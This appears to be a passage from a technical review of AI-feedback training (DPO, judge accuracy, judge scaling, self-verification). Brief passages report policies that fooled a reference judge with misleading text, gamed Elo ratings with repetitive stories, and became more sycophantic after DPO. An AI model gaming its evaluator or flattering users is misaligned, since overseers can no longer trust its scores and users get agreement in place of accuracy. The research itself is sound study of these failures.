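Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains of earlier open models almost entirely to a mismatch between a weak teacher and a strong judge. Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr in 2023, for example, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a dataset written with GPT-3.5, and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models. Comparing Zephyr before and after DPO therefore mixes the effect of learning from preferences with the effect of switching from GPT-3.5's supervision to GPT-4's.

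This argument doesn't apply to human feedback, because a hired writer may not put much care into thousands of long answers. A language model can write a good answer as easily as it can judge one. Judging can take more compute, since the model has to process the prompt and both answers.

The team also tested why Llama 7B gained so little. Its answers might have made poor training pairs, or the model might have been slow to learn from any pairs. To find out, they trained Llama 7B on the pairs collected for Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B on those collected for Llama 7B. The table gives win rates, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

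| Model trained | On Llama 7B's pairs | On Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved the result by 2.6 points, which could be noise, while changing the base model moved it by 23.5 points. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter far more here than whose answers the judge compared. But the change in pairs may have been small. In the main experiments, one answer in each pair came from the teacher and the other from the model itself. If these pairs were built the same way, the two sets shared half their answers.

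### Why copying can beat feedback

Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simulated choice among 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, labeled by true reward. For this second policy, the researchers fit a Bradley–Terry reward to the pairs and compute the ideal policy for $\beta = 0.1$. This policy improves on the student but earns much less than the one that imitates the teacher. The student rarely tries the best actions, so the comparisons contain almost no information about them.

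A version with three answers is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the student gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The student's expected reward is $0.29 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.155$. The ideal policy multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 0.25$ the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, so

$$\text{expected reward} = \frac{0.70 \times 0 + 2.14 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 1}{0.70 + 2.14 + 0.55} \approx 0.48.$$

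A teacher that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.75. At this setting, a student that copies this teacher well does much better than one that learns from perfect feedback.

The order reverses with a weaker penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000. The best answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.83, and the expected reward is 0.92. In principle, feedback can therefore make a student better than its teacher, as long as the student sometimes gives the best answer and the reward is accurate.

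Accuracy is the weak point, because a real reward model has to learn from samples. If the student writes two answers to the prompt, the chance that the pair includes the third answer is only 2%. A reward model with so few examples can easily misjudge it. Suppose the third answer is in fact worthless, but the reward model still gives it a score of 1. Training proceeds exactly as before, and only the true reward changes:

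| Policy | Probability of the third answer | True reward if the score is right | True reward if the answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the mistake reduces the reward by a third, but the policy is still better than the student. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy is worse than it was before training. A low $\beta$ helps only if the reward model accurately scores answers that were rare in its training data, where its scores are least reliable.

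### Objections to the experiment

Sharma and colleagues meant their set-up to favour AI feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, labelled the preference data and scored the results, so DPO trained directly for the test. But in the imitation runs, the evaluator had also written the training answers. The preference-leakage experiments suggest that evaluators are more biased towards models trained on their answers than towards models trained on their preferences, so GPT-4 may have scored the imitators too highly. The study included no human ratings, and this early version of AlpacaEval did not correct for answer length.

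Another objection is that the experiment used a single round of offline DPO, with all the pairs collected in advance. Online training, which uses new answers from the policy, partly solves the problem in the three-answer example. After one round at $\beta = 0.25$, the student gives the third answer 16% of the time, so about 30% of new pairs include it instead of 2%. This gives the reward model a fair chance to learn that answer's reward. If that reward is 1, a second round at the same $\beta$, with the improved policy as the new reference, raises the expected reward to 0.81, above the teacher's.

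Real models also do better with online training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model labelled every pair of answers in four public datasets, in place of human raters. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the team trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new answers. Both policies used the same loss function, and the online one had no additional access to the golden model.

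The golden model then measured how often each policy beat a strong baseline. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policy generally won more often on all four datasets, and its best win rate was higher. The lead was larger on summaries and helpful dialogue than on the other two. Both kinds of training eventually made the policy worse as it moved further from the SFT model.

Tang and colleagues then tried several explanations for the gap:

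- **Variety of answers.** They saved every pair that the online run had produced, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This closed most of the gap on one dataset but helped little on the others, so the order in which the policy meets the answers seems to matter.
- **Quality of answers.** Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy, which were much better than the original ones, hardly improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better.
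- **Size of the policy.** Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

The offline policies became better than the online ones at telling good answers from bad in the original dataset, yet they wrote worse answers. DPO and similar methods train a policy to rank a fixed set of answers, which it can learn to do without becoming much more likely to write the good ones.

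These results make it likely that offline DPO understates what GPT-4's feedback could have achieved. They don't show that online feedback would have beaten imitation of GPT-4, because Tang and colleagues had no stronger teacher to imitate. Their models were also small and old by 2024 standards. The online DPO experiment by Guo and colleagues didn't test online feedback against imitation either, since none of the policies its raters compared was trained to imitate the judge.

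The published version of Sharma and colleagues' paper includes a small online test. The team trained Mistral 7B with PPO, using a reward model that agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of held-out pairs. The best of five settings improved the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and considerably more for imitating GPT-4. The team suspects that limited computing power held PPO back. The evidence is weak, but an online method can do worse than an offline one if the training isn't tuned well.

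### Does the judge's choice matter?

Later open recipes make it possible to ask which part of the preference data produces the gains. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, follows the UltraFeedback approach with stronger models writing and judging the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tülu 3's developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from models such as Llama 3.1 70B, then had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. DPO then trained the policy to prefer the best answer over a lower-scoring one.

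Geng and colleagues removed both. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same prompts, but took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, without a judge comparing the answers.

| Preference data for DPO | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
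| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |

Answers from the small Qwen models worked as well as the full Tülu 3 data, and having GPT-4o choose between those answers instead of applying the size rule did not change the average score. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. On these benchmarks, then, the gain did not come from GPT-4o's judgement, its own answers or the answers of 70-billion-parameter models.

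The team's proposed explanation, which it calls delta learning, is that a model can learn something useful from the difference between two answers even when neither is good enough to copy. In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B wrote about 6 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with 3 headings reduced the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2 raised the number to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, even beyond the number in its examples. This extrapolation is helpful when the preferred answers differ in quality, but harmful when they differ in style.

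The claim that no stronger model was involved also needs qualifying. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the SFT model on average (57.5), but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2 for the SFT model. Some of the policy's later rise to 42.6 could be transfer from a model that was better at mathematics. Instruction following is more convincing evidence of improvement without a stronger model, because the policy rose from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen scored only 64.0.

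A recent attempt to extend the result largely failed. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with the preference dataset for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, another model from the Allen Institute for AI. That dataset contained answers from many models, ranked by a judge. They replaced those answers with ones from fixed pairs of models, such as Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and again counted the larger model's answer as better. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on fixed-pair data.

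Curci and colleagues blame habits of style. If the larger model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model uses bold type in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 20%. Looking for bold type then gives the right label 80% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not weaken the pattern. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers to mathematics problems. During training, the policies also learned to rank fixed-pair answers much more accurately than judge-ranked ones, without a matching gain on the benchmarks.

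When the team drew answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four policies improved more than they had with fixed pairs. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four remained well behind the results with judge-ranked data. The judge may explain the remaining gap, but no run had a judge relabel the new answers, and the original data also differed in other ways. This failed conceptual replication shows that the match with Tülu 3 that Geng and colleagues found is not a general rule, though it doesn't overturn their result.

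A judge can also improve behaviour that a benchmark average doesn't measure. For the chat version of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, the developers used 125,000 pairs labelled by model size and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from 23 open models' answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, the 7-billion-parameter model went along with users more than twice as often after DPO. The rate was lower in a model trained only on the GPT-4.1 pairs than in one trained only on the size-labelled pairs. The two sets of answers came from different models, so the judge's choices may not fully explain the difference.

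### When there is nothing left to copy

Imitation helps only while the teacher's answers are better, in some way the policy can learn, than those it has already trained on. The developers of the reasoning version of Olmo 3 seem to have passed that point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from about 2.3 million examples, many of them written by strong reasoning models. The team then tried two uses of the same new answers from Qwen3 32B:

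| Training | Average on 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 |
| More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 72.9 |

Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, much higher than the policy, yet imitating it made the policy worse on every benchmark. Training the policy to prefer Qwen's answers to very poor ones helped, especially in mathematics and programming, though instruction following fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The trained model also solved more competition problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so training did more than increase how often it gave answers it could already find. Sharma and colleagues reported the opposite result, probably because they started from different models. Their base models had seen little or no good chat data, so there was a lot to copy.

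Strictly speaking, this isn't AI feedback either, since no judge compared the answers. It shows that contrast between answers can still help after imitation stops helping, but it doesn't show that the contrast has to come from a judge. *Olmo 3* gives a practical reason for not using a judge. Ranking by a judge works best with answers from many different models, and few open reasoning models were available.

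The benefit of DPO also lasted through later training. In single runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning, mostly with automatic checks, raised the SFT model to 71.9 and the DPO model to 74.1.

That last stage did include an AI judge. A program can check answers to mathematics, code and precise instructions, but not ordinary chat, so Qwen3 32B scored each new chat answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. When the team trained only on precise instructions, the trained model followed them better but its AlpacaEval score fell. When they trained on all the tasks together, it kept both the improvement and its AlpacaEval score. The developers credit the judge's scores, which is plausible, but the mixture also added mathematics and code, and they did not report a run that left out only the judge.

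This is the kind of task where AI feedback has the clearest advantage over imitation, because a judge can penalise faults in the policy's own answers that no set of example answers would have covered. Developers are still working out how to combine this feedback with cheaper offline data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a new version of the open Swiss model, tests offline DPO, online DPO and several combinations of the two, and compares each with the SFT model it started from. These comparisons show what preference training adds. Measuring how much of that gain comes from copying would also require a run that spends the same effort on imitating the judge's own answers.

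## What happens as the judge and the trained model get larger?

Larger judges usually label more accurately, and policies trained with them usually score higher. In several experiments, however, the policy trained with the less accurate judge was better.

### Judge accuracy and size

Before using a language model as a judge, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two replies in 438 conversations that the researchers had written and ranked themselves. The best models already got more than 90% of the 221 conversations from earlier work right, so the team added 217 harder ones, including cases where an open but harmless reply should be ranked above an evasive one. Accuracy rose with model size. Written reasoning helped the larger models considerably, and averaging over five pieces of reasoning helped a little more. The researchers expected from the trend that models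 above 52 billion parameters would rival a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Lee and colleagues measured the same relationship on summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after swapping | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% |
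| Large | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% |

Much of the difference in agreement may come from position bias. If a judge's averaged label is no better than a coin toss whenever it picks the same position in both orders, the three judges would need to match people on 79%, 80% and 84% of the remaining pairs to reach the table's agreement rates. Those figures are much closer together than the table's 63% to 78%. The assumption is crude, because averaged probabilities can still lean the right way, and the pairs on which a small judge is consistent are probably the easier ones. But the estimate suggests that the smallest judge was held back more by position bias than by an inability to recognise a good summary.

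Newer models show the same trend with size. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with reference labels from 17 public datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models agreed with the labels 63.8% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 66.7% at 9 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion, a gain of about 2.5 points per doubling. Fine-tuning the 4-billion model on the full training set of about 37,500 pairs raised its agreement to 72.9%, higher than the 27-billion model reached without fine-tuning.

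A few hundred labels can also help. Cao and colleagues asked each judge about 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness, then fitted weights to combine the answers into an overall verdict. With 256 labels per dataset, this raised the 4-billion-parameter judge to 67.8%. In the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256. Full fine-tuning produced larger gains for three of the four judges they tried. It seems that a small set of labels can correct how a judge weighs the qualities, but improving how accurately it assesses each one takes many more.

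Specialised reward models complicate any ranking by size. For most prompts, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the good answer over three worse ones, so guessing would score 25%. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. Within a series, size still helped, but only a little. The team's reward model based on Llama 3.1 scored 72.8% at 8 billion parameters and 76.1% at 70 billion.

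A stronger judge's advantage depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between 2024 and early 2026. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o chose correctly 66.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, released nearly two years later, 95.6%. On MT-Bench comparisons labelled by human experts, the same models agreed with the experts 83.2% and 84.8% of the time. This difference is probably small because the experts' labels contain disagreement that no judge can predict.

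### Has position bias gone away?

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour one position. On that scale, the three PaLM 2 judges would score about 27, 9 and 8 points. The 2026 results range from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Between those extremes, size is a poor predictor of bias. GPT-5.4 scored 8.3, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.3.

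This measure can hide inconsistency, because a judge that contradicts itself on half of all pairs would still score zero if those contradictions favoured the first answer as often as the second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) instead counts contradictions directly, as Lee and colleagues did. Four judges chose between pairs of summaries shown in both orders. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models are far larger than most judges in training experiments, but both were less consistent than the largest version of PaLM 2 was on a different set of summaries.

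*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), by contrast, reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the newest language-model judges. Both results can be right, because DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025 and order probably matters most when two answers are nearly equal in quality, as competing summaries often are. Pairs sampled from one policy during training are likely to be just as close, so querying the judge in both orders is still a sensible precaution.

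### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Results from Lee and colleagues are an early sign that a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. Their reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. The test somewhat favoured human labels, because the held-out preferences came from the same data collection as the human training labels. Yet raters liked the resulting policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue, and the AI-feedback policy had the higher harmless rate for harmless dialogue.

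That explanation doesn't cover the two summary reward models that both learned from AI labels, where the less accurate model produced the better policy. The labels used to train that model agreed with people slightly more often than the other model's labels did, so something reversed the accuracy ranking during reward model training. With only two policies to compare, the result could be chance.

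Judge size had little effect on the policy's win rate in the same study. Replacing the large judge with one the size of the policy reduced agreement by 15 points, but the win rate over the SFT model fell only from 71% to 68%. After adjusting for length, it was 59% with either judge.

Larger studies also find a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies. Malik and colleagues later tested a newer benchmark of their own on 113 reward models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen in best-of-16 sampling, where a fixed model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. The team also used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter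 policy with PPO. The reasonably good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to roughly 60, so greater accuracy within that range added little.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These models had started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy had. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse. A developer who downloaded the top model on the leaderboard could therefore end up with a worse policy than one who trained a mediocre reward model from the policy's own starting checkpoint.

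Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while training doesn't. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a useful approximation. Let $R$ be the score that a trusted expert would give an answer, and $A$ the judge's score minus its average for the same prompt. If each training step raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to $A$, then the policy's average expert score changes by

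$$\Delta J \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,A(x,y)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step.

Suppose the policy writes four equally likely answers that deserve scores of 1, 5, 6 and 8, and a perfect ranking gives them values of $A$ of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The average product of score and $A$ is 5.5. It falls to 5.0 if a judge swaps the middle two answers, and to 3.5 if another judge swaps the bottom two. Both judges rank five of the six pairs correctly, so both are 83% accurate, but the first would improve the policy over 40% faster.

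The expectation is also over the current policy's answers, which change during training. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between judge and expert declined during training, and that a positive correlation did not always raise the expert's score. An accuracy test on a fixed set of answers can't detect that decline.

### Qwen3 judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It varied the size of both the judge and the trained model on creative writing, a task with no correct answer to check against. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

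The researchers used a reference judge with 32 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair got more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 pairs of stories, and trained smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

They trained judges of each size in two ways. The direct-answer judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to output only a verdict. The reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first and learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An attempt earned a reward if its verdict matched the reference judge's.

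The team then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Each run lasted about 460 steps of 192 prompts, or roughly 88,000 prompts. The reference judge compared stories from every tenth step to produce Elo ratings.

The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But the direct-answer judges trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings:

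| Policy | Judge | Lead of direct-answer training at its peak, in Elo | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

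Only five of the eight intervals exclude zero, and all eight reflect only the uncertainty from the stored comparisons. Each setting seems to have had one training run per type of judge, so nobody knows how much the ratings would change with another random seed.

In a related test, the team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps was less accurate than the one saved after 300 steps (79.2% versus 82.3%), but it produced a better policy.

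These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse as a source of rewards, because the judges differed in both training method and format. Without special training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced the better policy, which peaked at 542 Elo against 476. The reference judge was also a direct-answer model, and may share quirks with the smaller direct-answer judges that learned from it.

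To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints. It preferred the policy trained with a direct-answer judge 42 times, or 52.5%, with a margin of error from 42% to 63%. The researchers call this inconclusive, and it doesn't show which policy is better. It does suggest that the lead is smaller than the Elo gaps implied, because that policy should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons if those gaps had held for the new judge. Most of its advantage therefore seems to depend on the original reference judge, although the new judge also had different instructions and saw each pair in only one order.

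A policy could also get high ratings while writing repetitive stories. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a direct-answer judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from its best checkpoint opened with the same line. This repetition can't lower an Elo rating based on one-to-one comparisons, because the reference judge never sees the policy's other stories.

### What is a doubling worth?

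Raychev and colleagues summarised the effect of size by fitting a formula to the 16 combinations of policy, judge and judging method. It treats a policy's rating, averaged over its five best checkpoints, as a constant plus a fixed number of Elo points for each doubling of the policy and each doubling of the judge:

| Doubling | Direct-answer judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 176 Elo (73% win rate) | 119 Elo (66%) |
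| Judge size | 136 Elo (69% win rate) | 116 Elo (66%) |

Each win rate is the chance that the reference judge would prefer a story from the larger set-up. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings, which is less impressive than it sounds because it has six adjustable parameters for 16 data points. The researchers present it as a description of their runs and don't claim that it predicts new ones.

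The 176 Elo gain from doubling the policy's size includes any advantage the larger model had before training, because the ratings measure the quality of the finished stories. It therefore doesn't show how much more AI feedback adds to a larger policy. The judge figure doesn't have this problem, since it comes from training the same 4-billion-parameter policy with different judges.

The team varied policy size only with a 4-billion-parameter judge and judge size only with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They never trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge, so they didn't test the assumption that the gains from a larger policy and a larger judge add up.

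The gains from individual increases in judge size also differed from the average. Enlarging a direct-answer judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the policy by 46 Elo, and going from 8 to 14 billion raised it by 117. With reasoning judges, the 14-billion judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. The better way to split 12 billion parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the type of judge. With direct-answer judges, an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge beat a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion judge by 132 points, but with reasoning judges the 4-billion policy won by 86.

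In these experiments, a judge larger than the policy does seem to be useful. The 14-billion-parameter direct-answer judge was the best one for the 4-billion-parameter policy. But other choices can matter more than size. In separate runs, lowering the DPO penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating by about 740 Elo, which is more than five doublings of the judge's size would add at the fitted rate.

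### The nearest independent test

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale tested some of the same ideas in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They also trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a larger reference model, but they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference, chose prompts covering general requests, and trained the policies with GRPO. These differences make the study a conceptual replication of the size effect, even though it came first.

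The two studies agree on judge size. Liu and colleagues trained three policies with direct-answer judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the policies' scores from the reference model generally peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. Liu and colleagues did not fit a gain per doubling, so their results can't confirm the 136 Elo figure. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of policy size, because the policies came from different model families.

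The main results on reasoning judges conflict. The reference model scored policies trained with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges far higher than those trained with direct-answer judges. But the reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the reference model's written reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and trained the judges with reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the advantage disappeared. The high scores also came from text that fooled the reference model, so they are not evidence that the answers were better.

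Liu and colleagues' results make the gap between accuracy and usefulness even clearer. They measured agreement with the reference model using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then declined |
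| 14B, direct answer | 87.8 | Rose, then declined |
| 14B, direct answer with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then declined |

The judge with the highest agreement in this table gave a reward that failed, while a judge whose agreement was almost four points lower gave a reward that the reference model continued to rate favorably. Agreement on a fixed test set could not have predicted either outcome.

### Computing power for judging

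A developer can also use more compute on each judgement instead of using a larger judge. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that differed in how much they wrote before scoring an answer. Agreement with the reference model rose from 79.9 at about 43 tokens to 86.0 at about 200 and 89.3 at about 980. The policies generally scored higher too, though the same doubt applies about what those scores mean. Sampling several verdicts seems less worthwhile. In the creative-writing study, a majority vote over 5 or 16 pieces of reasoning improved accuracy only modestly, and the researchers decided this didn't justify the extra sampling during training.

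Running a reasoning judge takes considerable compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 processor-hours. Comparing answers in pairs takes even more compute. Eight answers to a prompt need 8 separate scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, and training took roughly six times as long.

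Neither study establishes how quality grows with the total compute used for reinforcement learning. Longer runs improved some policies and made others worse, so any such relationship would have to include the judge's quality as well as the number of training steps.

### Correcting a weak grader with expert feedback

A strong judge may not need to grade every answer. Ye and Benton had a weaker model do most of the grading and an expert correct it from time to time, with a stronger language model standing in for a human expert. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, another copy of it graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, Haiku graded them, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert.

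Training the policy directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Training with the weak grader alone recovered 8% of that gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points), and it still relied on the expert to decide when to stop.

One way to correct the grader is to rewrite its instructions. The expert model graded a sample of answers, and the researchers used its comments to produce a rubric for the grader. The other way is to fine-tune the grader on the expert's written assessments and repeat this with fresh answers as the policy changes. For the stories, the results were:

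| Correction | Expert gradings used | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Rubrics | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smallest | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, medium | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, largest | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

Tripling the number of gradings from the smallest to the medium setting made little difference, although unstable training late in those runs may have hidden a benefit. The largest setting used a third as many expert gradings as training on the expert's scores throughout. For the research plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gain with a tenth as many. On that task, rubrics did no better than leaving the grader uncorrected, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 could already recognize a good plan.

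The written comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores, with as many gradings as the largest setting, became unreliable within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. This fits the idea that a single score contains too little information to teach a grader why one answer is better. The result may also help human experts, who often find it easier to explain a fault than to score it consistently.

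The expert model that corrected the grader also measured the results, so a recovered gain shows that the expert model approved of the answers, not necessarily that they improved. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Even the smallest grading budgets that worked would require a lot of human time. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to assess a 1,000-word research plan, the first 3,000 gradings alone would take 750 hours.

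## Can a model improve from its own judgements?

A model that trains on its own judgements receives no outside information about which answers are good. It can still improve if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Suppose a model gets a mathematics question right in four attempts out of ten. If it can pick out the right attempts, even imperfectly, training on its picks will make right answers more common by teaching it to do consistently what it could already do some of the time.

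### The gap between judging and generating

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined this advantage formally. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, such as the share that are correct. A verifier $g$ scores the answers, and a rule $w$ turns the scores into weights. The simplest rule keeps answers above a threshold and drops the rest. If $f[w_g]$ stands for the reweighted answers, the generation–verification gap is

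$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

For self-improvement, $g$ and $f$ are the same model. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly, and when it verifies its own answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Correct answers then make up $0.48/(0.48+0.16) = 75\%$ of those it keeps, so the gap is 15 points. With the same acceptance rates, a model that is 96% accurate has a gap of only 2 points because it has little left to gain. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the distance to a perfect score. The relative gap is 38% for the first model and 49% for the second.

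They measured both gaps on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with base models from seven Qwen, Llama and Yi series. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each one once. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap, even though they got some questions right. When models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, but the absolute gap did not.

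The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it stayed below 1 point for every size of Qwen2, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited from filtering. It raised Qwen2 72B from 9% to 26% correct, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing because it couldn't carry out the check.

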